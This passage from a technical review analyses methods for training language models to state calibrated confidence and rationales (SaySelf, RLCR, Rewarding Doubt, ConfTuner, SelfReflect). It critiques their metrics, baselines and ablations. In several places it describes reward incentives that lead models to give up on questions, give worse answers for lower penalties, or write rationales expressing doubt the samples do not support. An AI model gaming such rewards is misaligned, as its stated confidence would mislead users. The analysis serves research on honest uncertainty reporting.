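Tan and colleagues prove a test for proper scoring rules of this kind. As confidence approaches zero, a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR passes because it gives zero for both. Brier-2 fails because it gives −1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and SaySelf fails because it gives −1 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one.

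They also observed that training with Brier-2 made the model give up on some questions, as the formula predicts. On a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing, a model trained only for correctness correctly answered 62.7 percent of the easiest questions and 21.0 percent of the hardest. With Brier-2, these figures fell to 53.0 and 9.6 percent, a much larger relative loss on the hard questions. With RLCR's reward, they were 63.2 and 20.3 percent. Brier-2 barely affected accuracy on ordinary HotpotQA or on one set of math problems, but reduced it to almost zero on another set.

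In the experiments by Damani and colleagues, RLCR reduced accuracy only slightly. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 62.1 percent on HotpotQA, against 63.0 percent with a reward for correctness alone, and its binned ECE was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On six datasets unlike the training data, the ECE averaged 0.21 instead of 0.46. This is a large improvement, but an average gap of 21 percentage points is still too wide for a user to take the stated confidence at face value. The later *RL-ARC* (2026) also combines the Brier score with a correctness reward, and adds confidence stated during the reasoning.

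### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) describes training that rewards only the model's confidence score. The model writes its answer first, and that answer then becomes a fixed part of the input. This protects accuracy, because the model cannot increase its reward by choosing a worse answer.

The researchers use a logarithmic reward: log c for a correct answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the model's stated confidence. Like the Brier score, it has its highest expected value when c equals p, the probability that the answer is correct, but it penalizes misplaced certainty far more severely. The model reports confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and the researchers treat 10 as 0.999 to cap the penalty. Before they rescale the rewards, raising the confidence in a wrong answer from 9 to 10 triples the penalty, from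 2.3 to 6.9. Under the Brier score, the same step raises it from 0.81 to 1.

On TriviaQA, this training reduced the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859. Accuracy stayed at 63.1 percent. Fixing the answer during training does not guarantee that accuracy will hold steady, because the same parameters produce both the answer and the confidence. With Llama 3.1, accuracy fell from 66.6 to 65.0 percent.

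The separation matters more for a logarithmic reward than for a quadratic one. Unless the logarithmic penalty is capped, it grows without limit as the model's confidence in a correct answer approaches zero, so no fixed reward for correctness can always outweigh it. Damani and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a guessing game in which a model saw up to five random draws and predicted the next from five options. When trained with a logarithmic score plus a reward for correctness, the model almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence. With RLCR's reward, it kept guessing and was right 34.4 percent of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version did not collapse and reached 59.5 percent accuracy.

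Damani and colleagues also tried applying the Brier reward only to the text after the answer. This prevented the collapse they had seen when rewarding the whole response this way, and accuracy stayed at 62.0 percent. But the AUROC was only 0.53, against 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that a model already trained for correctness may be a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may help each other. *Rewarding Doubt* reports a much better result, but with a different model, dataset and reward, so it does not show which explanation is right.

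### No term for the rationale

None of these formulas contains a term for what the model writes about its uncertainty. In SaySelf, two responses with the same answer and the same confidence earn the same reward, even if one rationale describes the model's real alternatives and the other invents them. Reinforcement learning still changes the rationales, because it adjusts the probability of all the text in a response. A sentence that tends to precede a well-chosen confidence score becomes more probable, whether or not it is accurate.

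The reward can encourage faithful rationales when the samples disagree mainly on questions the model gets wrong, because describing the disagreement should help the model choose a suitable score. It discourages faithfulness when all the samples agree on a wrong answer. A faithful rationale would then express no doubt, but the reward is higher for any text that leads to a low score, including doubts with no basis in the samples.

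RLCR offers some evidence of how explanations develop when their content isn't rewarded. Its models give an answer, analyze their uncertainty, and then state a confidence score. The analysis is rewarded only for being present and in the right place. On math problems, Damani and colleagues found that the analyses stayed generic and often didn't refer to specific steps in the solution, even though calibration improved. To get better analyses, they finetuned the model before reinforcement learning on 500 examples written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. AUROC on math then rose from 0.67 to 0.78, so more specific analyses may have helped the model judge its answers.

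They also measured how much the analysis contributes to the confidence score. When they instructed the HotpotQA model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the 0.37 of the model trained only for correctness, so most of the improvement did not depend on writing an analysis when answering. In a second test, they trained separate models to predict whether an answer was correct, some from solutions with an analysis and others from solutions without one. The analysis helped the smaller predictors but made little difference to one with 7 billion parameters, which could apparently get the same information from the solution itself.

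Both tests measure how well the text helps predict correctness, and neither checks the text against the model's samples. A direct comparison for SaySelf would rate its rationales against the samples before and after reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues published such ratings only for the finished model, so it is unknown whether reinforcement learning made the rationales more or less faithful.

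## Does the training make stated confidence track correct answers?

Xu and colleagues tested the finished model on six datasets. Only HotpotQA supplied training questions, so the other five show whether the model learned to judge its answers in general or only on questions like those it was trained on. TruthfulQA contains questions written to induce false answers. StrategyQA has true/false questions that take several steps of reasoning, and FEVER has statements to check against Wikipedia. HaluEval tests for made-up information, and ParaRel contains differently worded prompts for the same facts.

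### Comparison with six other methods

The researchers compared SaySelf with six other ways to get a confidence score from Mistral 7B. Three use the model without finetuning, by asking it for a score from 1 to 10, asking it whether its answer is correct, or counting how often the answer recurs among samples. The other three finetune the model, one on R-Tuning's "sure" and "unsure" labels, one on agreement among samples (after *Alignment for Honesty*), and one on the model's average accuracy on a cluster of similar questions (after Lin and colleagues).

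SaySelf had the lowest error and the highest AUROC on all six datasets. Its lead in AUROC was widest on HaluEval, at 0.732 against 0.584 for the best alternative, and narrowest on TruthfulQA, at 0.611 against 0.598. On HotpotQA it was 0.716 against 0.664. Even so, its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones only modestly well. At an AUROC of 0.61, someone given one right and one wrong answer who picked the one with higher confidence would be wrong nearly four times in ten.

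The method's advantages in error were smaller, from 0.004 on HotpotQA to 0.065 on ParaRel. Xu and colleagues report that most of them are statistically significant in a paired t-test, but don't specify whether the pairs are questions or training runs. If they are questions, the test can show that one trained model beats another, but not that the method itself is better. That would require a test over training runs, and there were three.

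Except on StrategyQA, SaySelf's single response came close in accuracy to self-consistency, which needs many responses. Self-consistency was ahead by 0.7 to 4.2 points on four datasets, and SaySelf was ahead by 3.0 points on HotpotQA. On StrategyQA, SaySelf scored 59.6 percent and self-consistency scored 37.0 percent, which is suspiciously low because random guessing would get about half of the true/false questions right. Xu and colleagues count a response as correct if it contains the annotated answer, so a response that reaches the right conclusion without using the expected word counts as wrong. Some of SaySelf's advantage on StrategyQA may therefore come from learning to phrase answers in the expected way.

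Several of the other baselines also look like failed runs. R-Tuning got only 14.3 percent of ParaRel questions right, while the other methods got between 40 and 66 percent. The untrained model answered 32.8 percent of HotpotQA questions correctly when the researchers then asked whether the answer was correct, but only 15.6 percent when they asked for a confidence score from 1 to 10. Asking about an answer the model has already given should not halve its accuracy. The 1-to-10 scores had an AUROC of 0.322, so wrong answers usually received higher confidence than right ones. SaySelf's lead is therefore partly due to baselines that were not working properly.

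### What the error measure rewards

The formula Xu and colleagues give for "ECE" averages |I − c| over individual answers, where I is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. Because it doesn't group answers into bins, it can penalize honest confidence more than false certainty, as in the first section's example of a model that is right 60 percent of the time.

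For an answer with probability p of being correct, the expected error is

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c = p + (1 − 2p)c,

which is a straight line in c. It is lowest at c = 1 when p is above 0.5 and at c = 0 when p is below. The previous section described a linear reward with the same property, which Xu and colleagues rejected in favor of the quadratic one. They then judged the results by a measure that favors the extreme claims they had designed the reward to discourage.

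It is therefore useful to compare SaySelf with a model that gives the same answers but whose stated confidence doesn't depend on the question. That model's error equals its accuracy if it always states 0 percent confidence, and its share of wrong answers if it always states 100 percent. The last column below gives the lower of these two errors at SaySelf's accuracy on each dataset.

| Dataset | SaySelf's error | Best alternative method | Best constant claim |
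|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.3558 | 0.3597 | 0.3585 (always 0%) |
| TruthfulQA | 0.3368 | 0.3437 | 0.4647 (always 100%) |
| StrategyQA | 0.3907 | 0.3957 | 0.4044 (always 100%) |
| FEVER | 0.3704 | 0.3973 | 0.4607 (always 100%) |
| HaluEval | 0.2661 | 0.2777 | 0.1575 (always 100%) |
| ParaRel | 0.3272 | 0.3926 | 0.3681 (always 100%) |

On HotpotQA, the dataset used for training, SaySelf's error is barely lower than that of a model that states zero confidence in every answer. On HaluEval, its error is much higher than that of a model that always states full confidence. SaySelf clearly beats constant confidence on TruthfulQA and FEVER, and does so by a smaller margin on ParaRel and StrategyQA. An error lower than any constant confidence would give means that the stated confidence carries some information about correctness, which agrees with the AUROC figures.

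However, this error is not enough to determine whether SaySelf is overconfident. The HotpotQA error fits a model whose confidence averages 80 percent on right answers and 44 percent on wrong ones. That model would average 57 percent confidence with 36 percent accuracy, so its binned ECE would be at least 0.21. The error also fits a model that averages 50 percent on right answers and 28 percent on wrong ones. Its average confidence would match its accuracy, and its binned ECE could be close to zero. The SaySelf results do not distinguish between these two cases.

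It is also unclear whether the printed formula produced the published numbers. According to the instructions in the code Xu and colleagues released, the main results come from a script called evaluate.py. Some of those results are hard to reconcile with the formula. For example, the version of SaySelf trained without rationales had an accuracy of 0.496 on TruthfulQA. If its right and wrong answers had the same average confidence, the formula could not give an error below 0.496. The published error is 0.361, which under the formula would require right answers to have averaged at least 27 percentage points more confidence than wrong ones.

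Yet the AUROC for the same model and dataset is 0.495, so right answers outranked wrong ones no more often than they would by chance. Both figures can be correct only if the confidence scores have an unusual distribution. For example, half of the right answers might have had nearly full confidence while the other half ranked below almost all the wrong ones. It seems more likely that the script doesn't calculate the error with the printed formula, or that the two measures cover different sets of answers, perhaps because responses without a readable score were left out of one. The comparison with constant claims holds for the printed formula but would need redoing if the script uses another.

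AUROC is the better evidence that SaySelf's confidence tracks correctness. It depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so a model cannot improve it by giving every answer 100 percent confidence.

### Llama 3 and unanswerable questions

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3 8B with three of the six datasets. SaySelf again had the lowest error on each, with 0.330 on HotpotQA, 0.384 on FEVER and 0.243 on HaluEval. Finetuning on agreement among samples came closest, with 0.353, 0.394 and 0.303. Stating the same confidence for every answer in a dataset, set at the best value for that dataset, would have scored 0.428, 0.388 and 0.145, so SaySelf was clearly better than a constant only on HotpotQA. The paper doesn't report AUROC, the better of the two measures, for Llama 3.

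SaySelf was less accurate on all three datasets than the untrained Llama 3 when the latter was asked for an answer and a confidence score. Accuracy fell from 47.6 to 42.8 percent on HotpotQA, from 62.8 to 61.3 percent on FEVER and from 88.8 to 85.5 percent on HaluEval. Xu and colleagues describe this as no significant loss, but the drop on HotpotQA is about a tenth of the untrained model's correct answers.

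The untrained model's error on HaluEval was 0.775, although it answered 88.8 percent of the questions correctly. Under the printed formula, its average confidence in its correct answers must have been at most 25 percent. Language models usually overstate their confidence when asked for a score, so a figure this low suggests that the evaluation misread the scores. The fall from 0.775 to 0.243 is the largest improvement over any baseline in the Llama 3 experiments, but it probably has little to do with calibration.

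SaySelf also measures its model's average confidence on SQUADRUN, a dataset that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. A model whose confidence reflects the limits of its knowledge should be less confident on the unanswerable ones.

| Method (Mistral 7B) | Unanswerable | Answerable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaySelf | 0.496 | 0.741 | 0.244 |
| Asking whether the answer is correct | 0.868 | 0.997 | 0.130 |
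| Agreement among samples | 0.232 | 0.356 | 0.124 |
| Asking for a score from 1 to 10 | 0.670 | 0.765 | 0.095 |
| R-Tuning | 0.761 | 0.821 | 0.060 |
| Finetuning on agreement | 0.438 | 0.450 | 0.012 |
| Finetuning on accuracy by cluster | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.000 |

SaySelf's gap is nearly twice the next largest, even though it was trained on a different dataset in which every question had an answer. This is some of the better evidence that the training generalizes. The two finetuned baselines at the bottom of the table barely distinguish the two kinds of question.

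However, the gap favors methods that use more of the scale. Agreement among samples fell by 35 percent from answerable to unanswerable questions, and SaySelf's confidence fell by 33 percent. SaySelf's average of 0.50 on unanswerable questions is also far too high, because no substantive answer to such a question can be correct. Agreement among samples was much closer to zero. A user would also need to know how far the scores for the two kinds of question overlap, but Xu and colleagues report only the averages. Averages of 0.50 and 0.74 could come from two nearly separate groups of scores or from two groups that mostly coincide.

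### What happened without the rationales

To test whether writing a rationale before the score helps, Xu and colleagues finetuned Mistral 7B on the same kind of answers and scores with the rationales removed. The error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.356 to 0.375, but the AUROC fell from 0.716 to 0.493. The error rose by no more than 0.024 on TruthfulQA, StrategyQA and FEVER, and by about 0.15 on HaluEval and ParaRel. The table shows the AUROC for four versions of the training.

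| Training | HotpotQA | TruthfulQA | StrategyQA | FEVER | HaluEval | ParaRel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SaySelf | 0.716 | 0.611 | 0.607 | 0.648 | 0.732 | 0.682 |
| SaySelf without reinforcement learning | 0.652 | 0.568 | 0.591 | 0.580 | 0.593 | 0.600 |
| Answers and scores, no rationales | 0.493 | 0.495 | 0.457 | 0.483 | 0.489 | 0.485 |
| Answers only | 0.526 | 0.572 | 0.574 | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.582 |

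Xu and colleagues conclude that the rationales contribute significantly to calibration. If the third row is reliable, the rationales account for nearly all of it, because without them the confidence scores do not help separate right answers from wrong ones.

But the third row is strange, because the model's AUROC is below 0.5 on all six datasets. This means it tended to state slightly higher confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A model that always states the same confidence has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and one that states random scores should land slightly above 0.5 on some datasets and slightly below on others.

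A partial explanation is that the model learned to give nearly the same score to every answer. SaySelf's supervised objective allows this because it rewards predicting the most common label when the model cannot tell questions apart. Cacioli found a similar effect in Gemma 3 4B after filtering out most of the low-confidence examples, but SaySelf's data has more low scores than that, so the two cases are only loosely comparable. Nearly constant scores would explain values close to 0.5, but not why six values fall on the same side of it. They also conflict with the low error on TruthfulQA discussed above.

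The last row makes the result harder to accept. That version was trained only to give correct answers, without examples of rationales or confidence scores, yet it had a higher AUROC on every dataset than the version trained on scores but not rationales. Taken at face value, this means that teaching Mistral 7B which score to give made its scores less informative. Something probably went wrong in training or evaluating the version without rationales. If so, the gap between it and full SaySelf overstates what the rationales contribute.

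The accuracy results are also suspicious. Without rationales, accuracy fell from 59.6 to 42.2 percent on StrategyQA, from 84.3 to 76.5 percent on HaluEval and from 63.2 to 57.1 percent on ParaRel. SaySelf writes its rationale after the answer, so training on rationales could improve answers only indirectly, through the parameters that produce both. But 42.2 percent is again below what guessing would achieve on true/false questions, which suggests that the evaluation failed to recognize many answers. Counting right answers as wrong would also distort the AUROC and the calibration error.

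It is also unclear which version of SaySelf is the right one to compare against. Xu and colleagues describe the rationales as missing from the supervised stage and do not mention the reinforcement learning stage. If they skipped that stage, the third row should be compared with the second, and the difference on HotpotQA shrinks from 0.22 to 0.16. If they included it, the quadratic reward taught the model nothing about ranking its answers. That would be surprising, because *Rewarding Doubt* greatly improved AUROC with a similar reward and no rationale, and Cacioli's second experiment did so with supervised labels alone. Those two results show that rationales are not necessary for useful confidence scores, whatever their effect in SaySelf.

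If the benefit is real, whatever its size, it could have several causes. A rationale that names a strong alternative may lead the model to give a lower score, which is the explanation Xu and colleagues favor. The rationales GPT-4 wrote also contain percentages or phrases such as "a high probability", so the model may learn to estimate its confidence in words first, then convert them into a number. Or the content might not matter at all, because each additional token gives the model another round of computation before it gives a score, and a sentence or two of any text would provide that.

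Two controls could separate these possibilities. One would train the model with irrelevant text, as long as the rationale, between the answer and the score. The other would pair each question with a rationale written for a different question with the same score. If the first control matched SaySelf, the extra computation would explain the benefit. If only the second did, the wording of the doubt would matter but its subject would not. Xu and colleagues ran neither control, so their ablation supports including the rationale in training but doesn't show that its account of the uncertainty is what helps.

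### Later reruns

Other researchers have since used SaySelf as a baseline for their own methods. Their comparisons supply measurements missing from the original paper, including the standard ECE, but need some caution because people tend to tune their own method more carefully than the baselines.

In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) retrained SaySelf on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B. They tested each model on HotpotQA and on four datasets outside the training data: GSM8K, TriviaQA, StrategyQA and TruthfulQA. The table shows their results averaged over those four.

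| Model and test data | ECE, untrained | ECE, SaySelf | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, SaySelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HotpotQA | 0.480 | 0.336 | 0.688 | 0.660 |
| Llama, other four | 0.226 | 0.228 | 0.568 | 0.575 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 0.631 | 0.540 | 0.686 | 0.697 |
| Qwen, other four | 0.315 | 0.292 | 0.598 | 0.599 |
| Ministral, HotpotQA | 0.677 | 0.554 | 0.520 | 0.648 |
| Ministral, other four | 0.380 | 0.370 | 0.522 | 0.556 |

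SaySelf reduced ECE on HotpotQA by 9 to 14 points, but the remaining gaps of 34 to 55 points are far too large for a user to take the stated confidence literally. ECE hardly changed on the other four datasets. AUROC improved noticeably only for Ministral. These results are much weaker than the original ones and give little support to the claim that the training carries over to new kinds of questions.

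They are not a full replication, however. Li and colleagues used Xu and colleagues' published training data, in which the scores and rationales describe disagreements among Mistral 7B's samples. A question on which those samples disagreed may be easy for Qwen, which would then learn to express Mistral 7B's uncertainty instead of its own. Ministral, which Li and colleagues describe as an enhanced variant of Mistral 7B, benefited most. That fits this explanation, but Ministral also started with the worst AUROC and so had the most room to improve. Li and colleagues also used the same prompting strategy for every method, which would have put SaySelf at a disadvantage if the prompt left no place for a rationale before the score.

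ConfTuner itself uses no rationales and no repeated sampling. The model answers each question once, and the training looks at the probability q<sub>i</sub> that it assigns to each possible confidence i from 0 to 100. The loss, which training tries to minimize, is

Σ q<sub>i</sub> (I − i/100)².

This loss is the Brier score averaged over the numbers the model might state, so the model does best by putting all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being correct. The loss penalizes numbers more the further off they are, whereas SaySelf's supervised objective treats every number other than the label as equally wrong.

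With 2,000 questions and one response to each, ConfTuner reduced ECE on HotpotQA to 0.041 for Llama and 0.103 for Ministral, but Qwen's remained at 0.421. Its average AUROC across all five datasets was between 0.67 and 0.69 for the three models, against 0.57 to 0.62 for SaySelf. Training took four minutes, compared with 120 for SaySelf, whose data had also required nine million sampled responses. This comparison favors training directly on whether answers are right over learning from written accounts of disagreement, if the aim is stated confidence that tracks correctness.

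In *Scaling with Confidence*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) include SaySelf as a baseline but describe it as a reward consisting only of the Brier score. Their comparison therefore tests SaySelf's reinforcement learning without its finetuning on rationales. They trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Llama 3.2 3B on mathematics, science and logic problems, then tested them on held-out problems of the same kinds and on two exam-style datasets, AGIEval and MMLU. The figures below are averages over these three tests.

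| Model and reward | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 54.9% | 0.554 | 0.337 |
| Qwen, correctness only | 65.3% | 0.550 | 0.300 |
| Qwen, Brier score only ("SaySelf") | 56.6% | 0.761 | 0.117 |
| Qwen, RLCR | 64.4% | 0.674 | 0.163 |
| Llama, untrained | 43.9% | 0.569 | 0.276 |
| Llama, correctness only | 48.9% | 0.549 | 0.380 |
| Llama, Brier score only ("SaySelf") | 23.3% | 0.667 | 0.081 |
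| Llama, RLCR | 46.7% | 0.709 | 0.112 |

Training with the Brier score made Qwen's confidence considerably more informative, with an AUROC of 0.761, without using SaySelf's rationale data. This is further evidence that the failed ablation does not prove that confidence training needs rationales. In the same experiments, supervised finetuning on the share of correct answers among ten samples, also without rationales, gave AUROCs of 0.706 to 0.753 for Qwen but only 0.572 to 0.628 for Llama, so its results vary a great deal with the model.

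Agreement among ten samples also separated right from wrong answers better here than in the original SaySelf tests. Its AUROC was 0.711 to 0.762 for Qwen and 0.644 to 0.787 for Llama, compared with the 0.494 to 0.584 that Xu and colleagues reported for Mistral 7B. The models and questions differ, but the gap adds to the doubts about how well the original baselines worked.

The ECE figures in this study come from bins of only 20 answers, so chance alone would usually keep them well above zero. If a model states 50 percent confidence in 20 answers and each has exactly a 50 percent chance of being right, the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin will still average about 0.09. Values such as 0.081 and 0.117 are therefore close to what a perfectly calibrated model would score.

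Llama achieved its low ECE while losing nearly half its accuracy. On the held-out problems, its accuracy fell from 37.2 percent to 13.1 percent, with an ECE of 0.060. This fits the incentive to give wrong answers described in the previous section. The original SaySelf model largely kept its accuracy, but these results make it risky to assume that another model, or a longer run with the same reward, would keep its accuracy too.

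## How can one test whether a rationale describes the model's own uncertainty?

A direct way to test whether SaySelf's rationales are faithful is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and compare its answers with the rationale. If a rationale mentions doubt between Vienna and Budapest, the model should give both cities, in roughly the proportions the rationale suggests. Calibration results cannot show whether the rationales are faithful.

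Comparing a sentence with dozens of answers is harder than comparing a percentage with a share of samples. Someone has to decide which omissions matter, how heavily to penalize an invented detail, and what share of samples "probably" stands for. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 for these judgments, while Kirchhof and colleagues replaced most of them with a word-prediction task.

### GPT-4 as the judge

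To test a rationale, Xu and colleagues sampled several new responses to the question, clustered them as they had for the training data, and kept one response per cluster. GPT-4 then received the question, the rationale, and these responses, each with its cluster's share of the samples. It wrote a short assessment of whether the rationale explained the inconsistency among the responses, then gave a score of up to 10.

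The budget for GPT-4 allowed 100 cases per dataset. The models trained with other methods had never learned to write rationales, so the researchers asked each one to explain the confidence it had just stated. The table shows the average scores.

| Dataset | SaySelf | Best alternative | Method of the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 8.3 | 6.7 | R-Tuning |
| TruthfulQA | 8.6 | 7.8 | Untrained model |
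| StrategyQA | 5.5 | 8.1 | Finetuning on agreement |
| FEVER | 7.8 | 7.6 | Finetuning on agreement |
| HaluEval | 8.5 | 8.0 | Finetuning on agreement |
| ParaRel | 7.4 | 7.2 | Asking whether the answer is correct |

SaySelf led on five of the six datasets, but Xu and colleagues give no margins of error. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages of 100 scores has a standard error of about 0.28. Chance could then easily explain the leads of 0.2 on FEVER and ParaRel, but not the lead of 1.6 on HotpotQA.

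On StrategyQA, three of the five alternatives scored higher than SaySelf. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the true/false format, which usually leaves only one or two clusters per question and makes the scores vary a lot. But high variance makes an average less certain, not lower. Even if every score had been either 0 or 10, the gap of 2.6 points would be about four standard errors. It seems more likely that SaySelf's model, trained to describe conflicting facts, described conflicts even where its samples contained hardly any.

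The paper also presents two detailed examples, one of which concerns the founding year of the town where the Howard Centre is located. The rationale describes Letchworth, founded in 1903, as more likely than Welwyn Garden City, founded in 1920, and Cambridge as very unlikely. The Howard Centre is in Welwyn Garden City, so the rationale favors the wrong town, but all three towns are answers the model gives in the responses sampled afterward. Xu and colleagues chose both examples, which therefore illustrate what the model can do but not how often it does it.

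### What the ratings leave open

Xu and colleagues prioritized questions with several clusters when choosing the 100 cases. Some expression of doubt is appropriate on all such questions, so the test rarely detects when a model expresses doubt it doesn't have. This error can be common. When Kirchhof and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 72B to reason about the possible answers and then summarize them, the summary listed several answers on 36 percent of all questions even though the model's samples largely agreed on one.

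The alternatives were also at a disadvantage because only SaySelf's model was trained to write the kind of text that GPT-4's evaluation favored. Another model explaining its confidence might write that a film is well known, which is a sensible reason but does not describe any disagreement among samples. A fairer comparison would have given the untrained Mistral 7B the instructions and the example that GPT-4 received when it wrote the training data. Some of SaySelf's lead on HotpotQA may therefore come from training on the format.

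GPT-4's scoring instructions contain one worked example, which reuses the "Sky High" question and rationale from the instructions for writing the training data. The example gives the rationale a score of 9, despite the overstated share, missing samples and unsupported reason described earlier. The accompanying assessment describes the text as clear, well-structured and logical, and doesn't mention the proportions. GPT-4 therefore had an example to follow for giving high scores to texts that had these faults but resembled the training data.

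GPT-4 also wrote the rationales that SaySelf's model was trained to imitate. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a comparison can be distorted when the judge also wrote the training data. They finetuned copies of Mistral 7B on responses written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge which copy answered better. They measured bias as the percentage by which a copy's win rate under the model that wrote its training responses exceeds its average win rate under the two judges being compared.

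With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, the bias averaged 23.6 percent over two benchmarks. A bias of that size would appear if each judge gave its own student 62 percent of the wins and the other judge gave that student 38 percent. But with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the bias was practically zero. Li and colleagues also found more bias toward smaller students and on subjective questions. SaySelf uses a fairly small student and a subjective rating, so its scores may well be inflated, but these results cannot show by how much.

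Model judges also tend to mark down answers that contain hedges, whereas people hardly do, according to *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). Human judges in the study correctly judged 87.3 percent of answers without hedges and 87.0 percent of answers with them. A model judge might therefore give a SaySelf rationale a low score for admitting a doubt that the samples confirm.

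To check GPT-4's scores, Xu and colleagues had two PhD students rate rationales for 200 randomly chosen questions. The students' average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.89 with GPT-4's, which is high for such a loosely defined task. But the students followed the same instructions as GPT-4, so any leniency in those instructions would affect both sets of ratings. The rank correlation also wouldn't change if either GPT-4 or the students added two points to every score. More importantly, the paper does not specify whether the 200 cases included rationales from other methods. If they all came from SaySelf, the correlation cannot show whether GPT-4 favored SaySelf over the alternatives.

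The scores also lack a reference score for a fluent but irrelevant rationale. The alternatives averaged between 4.2 and 8.1 for texts that often had a different purpose, so a score of 6 may be easy to get. Scoring each rationale against the samples for a different question would provide this reference score. Xu and colleagues also did not rate the versions from their ablation study.

### Predicting the model's next answer

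*SelfReflect* (ICLR 2026) starts by defining a perfect summary of a model's answers as one that lets a reader predict the model's next answer as well as they could from the answers themselves.

Statisticians call a summary predictively sufficient if it keeps everything that helps to predict the next observation. Suppose a bent coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses. "Seven heads out of ten" is as useful for predicting the next toss as the full record, because the order of the tosses makes no difference. "Mostly heads" is less useful because it could also describe nine heads out of ten.

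For a language model, let A₁, …, A<sub>N</sub> be the sampled answers to a question, S a summary written from them, and B a further answer from the same model. The summary is ideal if

I(A₁, …, A<sub>N</sub>; B) = I(S; B),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Because S is written from the samples alone, it cannot hold more information about B than they do. Kirchhof and colleagues prove that the condition is equivalent to

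p(B | A₁, …, A<sub>N</sub>) = p(B | S),

so the samples and the summary must lead to the same probabilities for the next answer.

Taken literally, this definition would also accept an unreadable code, such as a different serial number for every possible set of samples, because the code would lose no information. The metric avoids this problem by having a second language model, the judge, estimate both probabilities from the text, since the judge could not infer anything about the samples from a serial number.

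Comparing the probabilities of all possible answers is impractical, so the metric hides one word of an answer at a time. Kirchhof and colleagues prove that, if no answer has a probability of zero, the two distributions over whole answers are equal exactly when they give the same probabilities for every hidden word, given the rest of the answer. The proof turns one answer into another by replacing one word at a time. Each replacement changes the answer's probability by a ratio that depends only on the predictions for that word. If the predictions always match, so do the ratios, and since each distribution must add up to 1, the distributions are equal.

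### A worked example

The paper illustrates the metric with the question of who was Australia's first prime minister. The summary being tested gives Sir Edmund Barton a probability of 70 percent, states that he was elected in 1901, and mentions Andrew Fisher and "Edmund Deakin" as alternatives. A new answer from the model reads "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901", with the surname hidden. The judge fills it in twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading 50 sampled answers.

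| Missing word | Probability after the summary | Probability after the samples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barton | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Deakin | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Fisher | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| All other words | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The metric compares the two columns using the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. When all words count as equally far apart, it is half the sum of the differences:

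W₁(p, r) = ½ Σ |p<sub>w</sub> − r<sub>w</sub>|,

where p<sub>w</sub> and r<sub>w</sub> are the two probabilities of word w. Here the distance is ½ × (0.08 + 0.10 + 0.00 + 0.02) = 0.10, because the summary makes Deakin seem more likely than the samples do. The full metric is the average

SelfReflect = E[W₁(p<sub>J</sub>(B<sub>i</sub> | Q, S, B<sub>−i</sub>), p<sub>J</sub>(B<sub>i</sub> | Q, A₁, …, A<sub>N</sub>, B<sub>−i</sub>))],

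where p<sub>J</sub> stands for the judge's predictions, Q for the question, B<sub>i</sub> for the hidden word and B<sub>−i</sub> for the rest of the answer. A lower score is better.

For the published results, Kirchhof and colleagues used 1,000 questions per dataset and 50 new answers to each question, hiding every word in turn except very common ones such as "the". The judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, tends to put nearly all the probability on one word, which would make a synonym count as completely wrong, so they flattened its predictions with a temperature of 5. One run took 67 minutes on eight A100 processors, while a rougher estimate from 500 questions and ten answers to each took nine minutes.

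A second example shows how the metric responds to different kinds of errors. When asked who received the first Nobel Prize in Physics, the model named Wilhelm Röntgen in four of seven answers, Hendrik Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman in two, and Henri Becquerel in one. Some of the answers also described the prizewinners' work.

| Summary | SelfReflect score |
|---|---|
| Röntgen only | 0.102 |
| Most likely Röntgen, possibly the others | 0.084 |
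| Most likely Röntgen for discovering X-rays, possibly the others | 0.078 |
| Most likely Becquerel, possibly the others | 0.092 |

A summary that named every alternative but ranked them wrongly scored better here than one that named only Röntgen, the most frequent answer and the correct one. The fuller summary is more useful to someone who wants to know what to check, but someone who will act on the first name they read would be better off with "Röntgen". Even the best summary's score is far from zero, partly because it omits Zeeman's work and partly because the judge's predictions are noisy.

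Unlike the test by Xu and colleagues, the metric doesn't single out questions on which the samples disagree. When all samples give the same answer, the best summary is that answer, and expressing doubt worsens the score.

Kirchhof and colleagues applied SelfReflect to models they had finetuned on summaries, which improved little beyond the training questions, and to models given their own samples in the prompt, which did better. They did not score SaySelf's model. Doing so would require showing the judge the answer together with the rationale, since the rationale often leaves the answer out. It would also require choosing a sampling temperature. SaySelf's training data describes samples drawn at a higher temperature than SelfReflect uses, so a rationale could lose points for describing the wider spread of answers in that data.

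### Can the metric tell good summaries from slightly worse ones?

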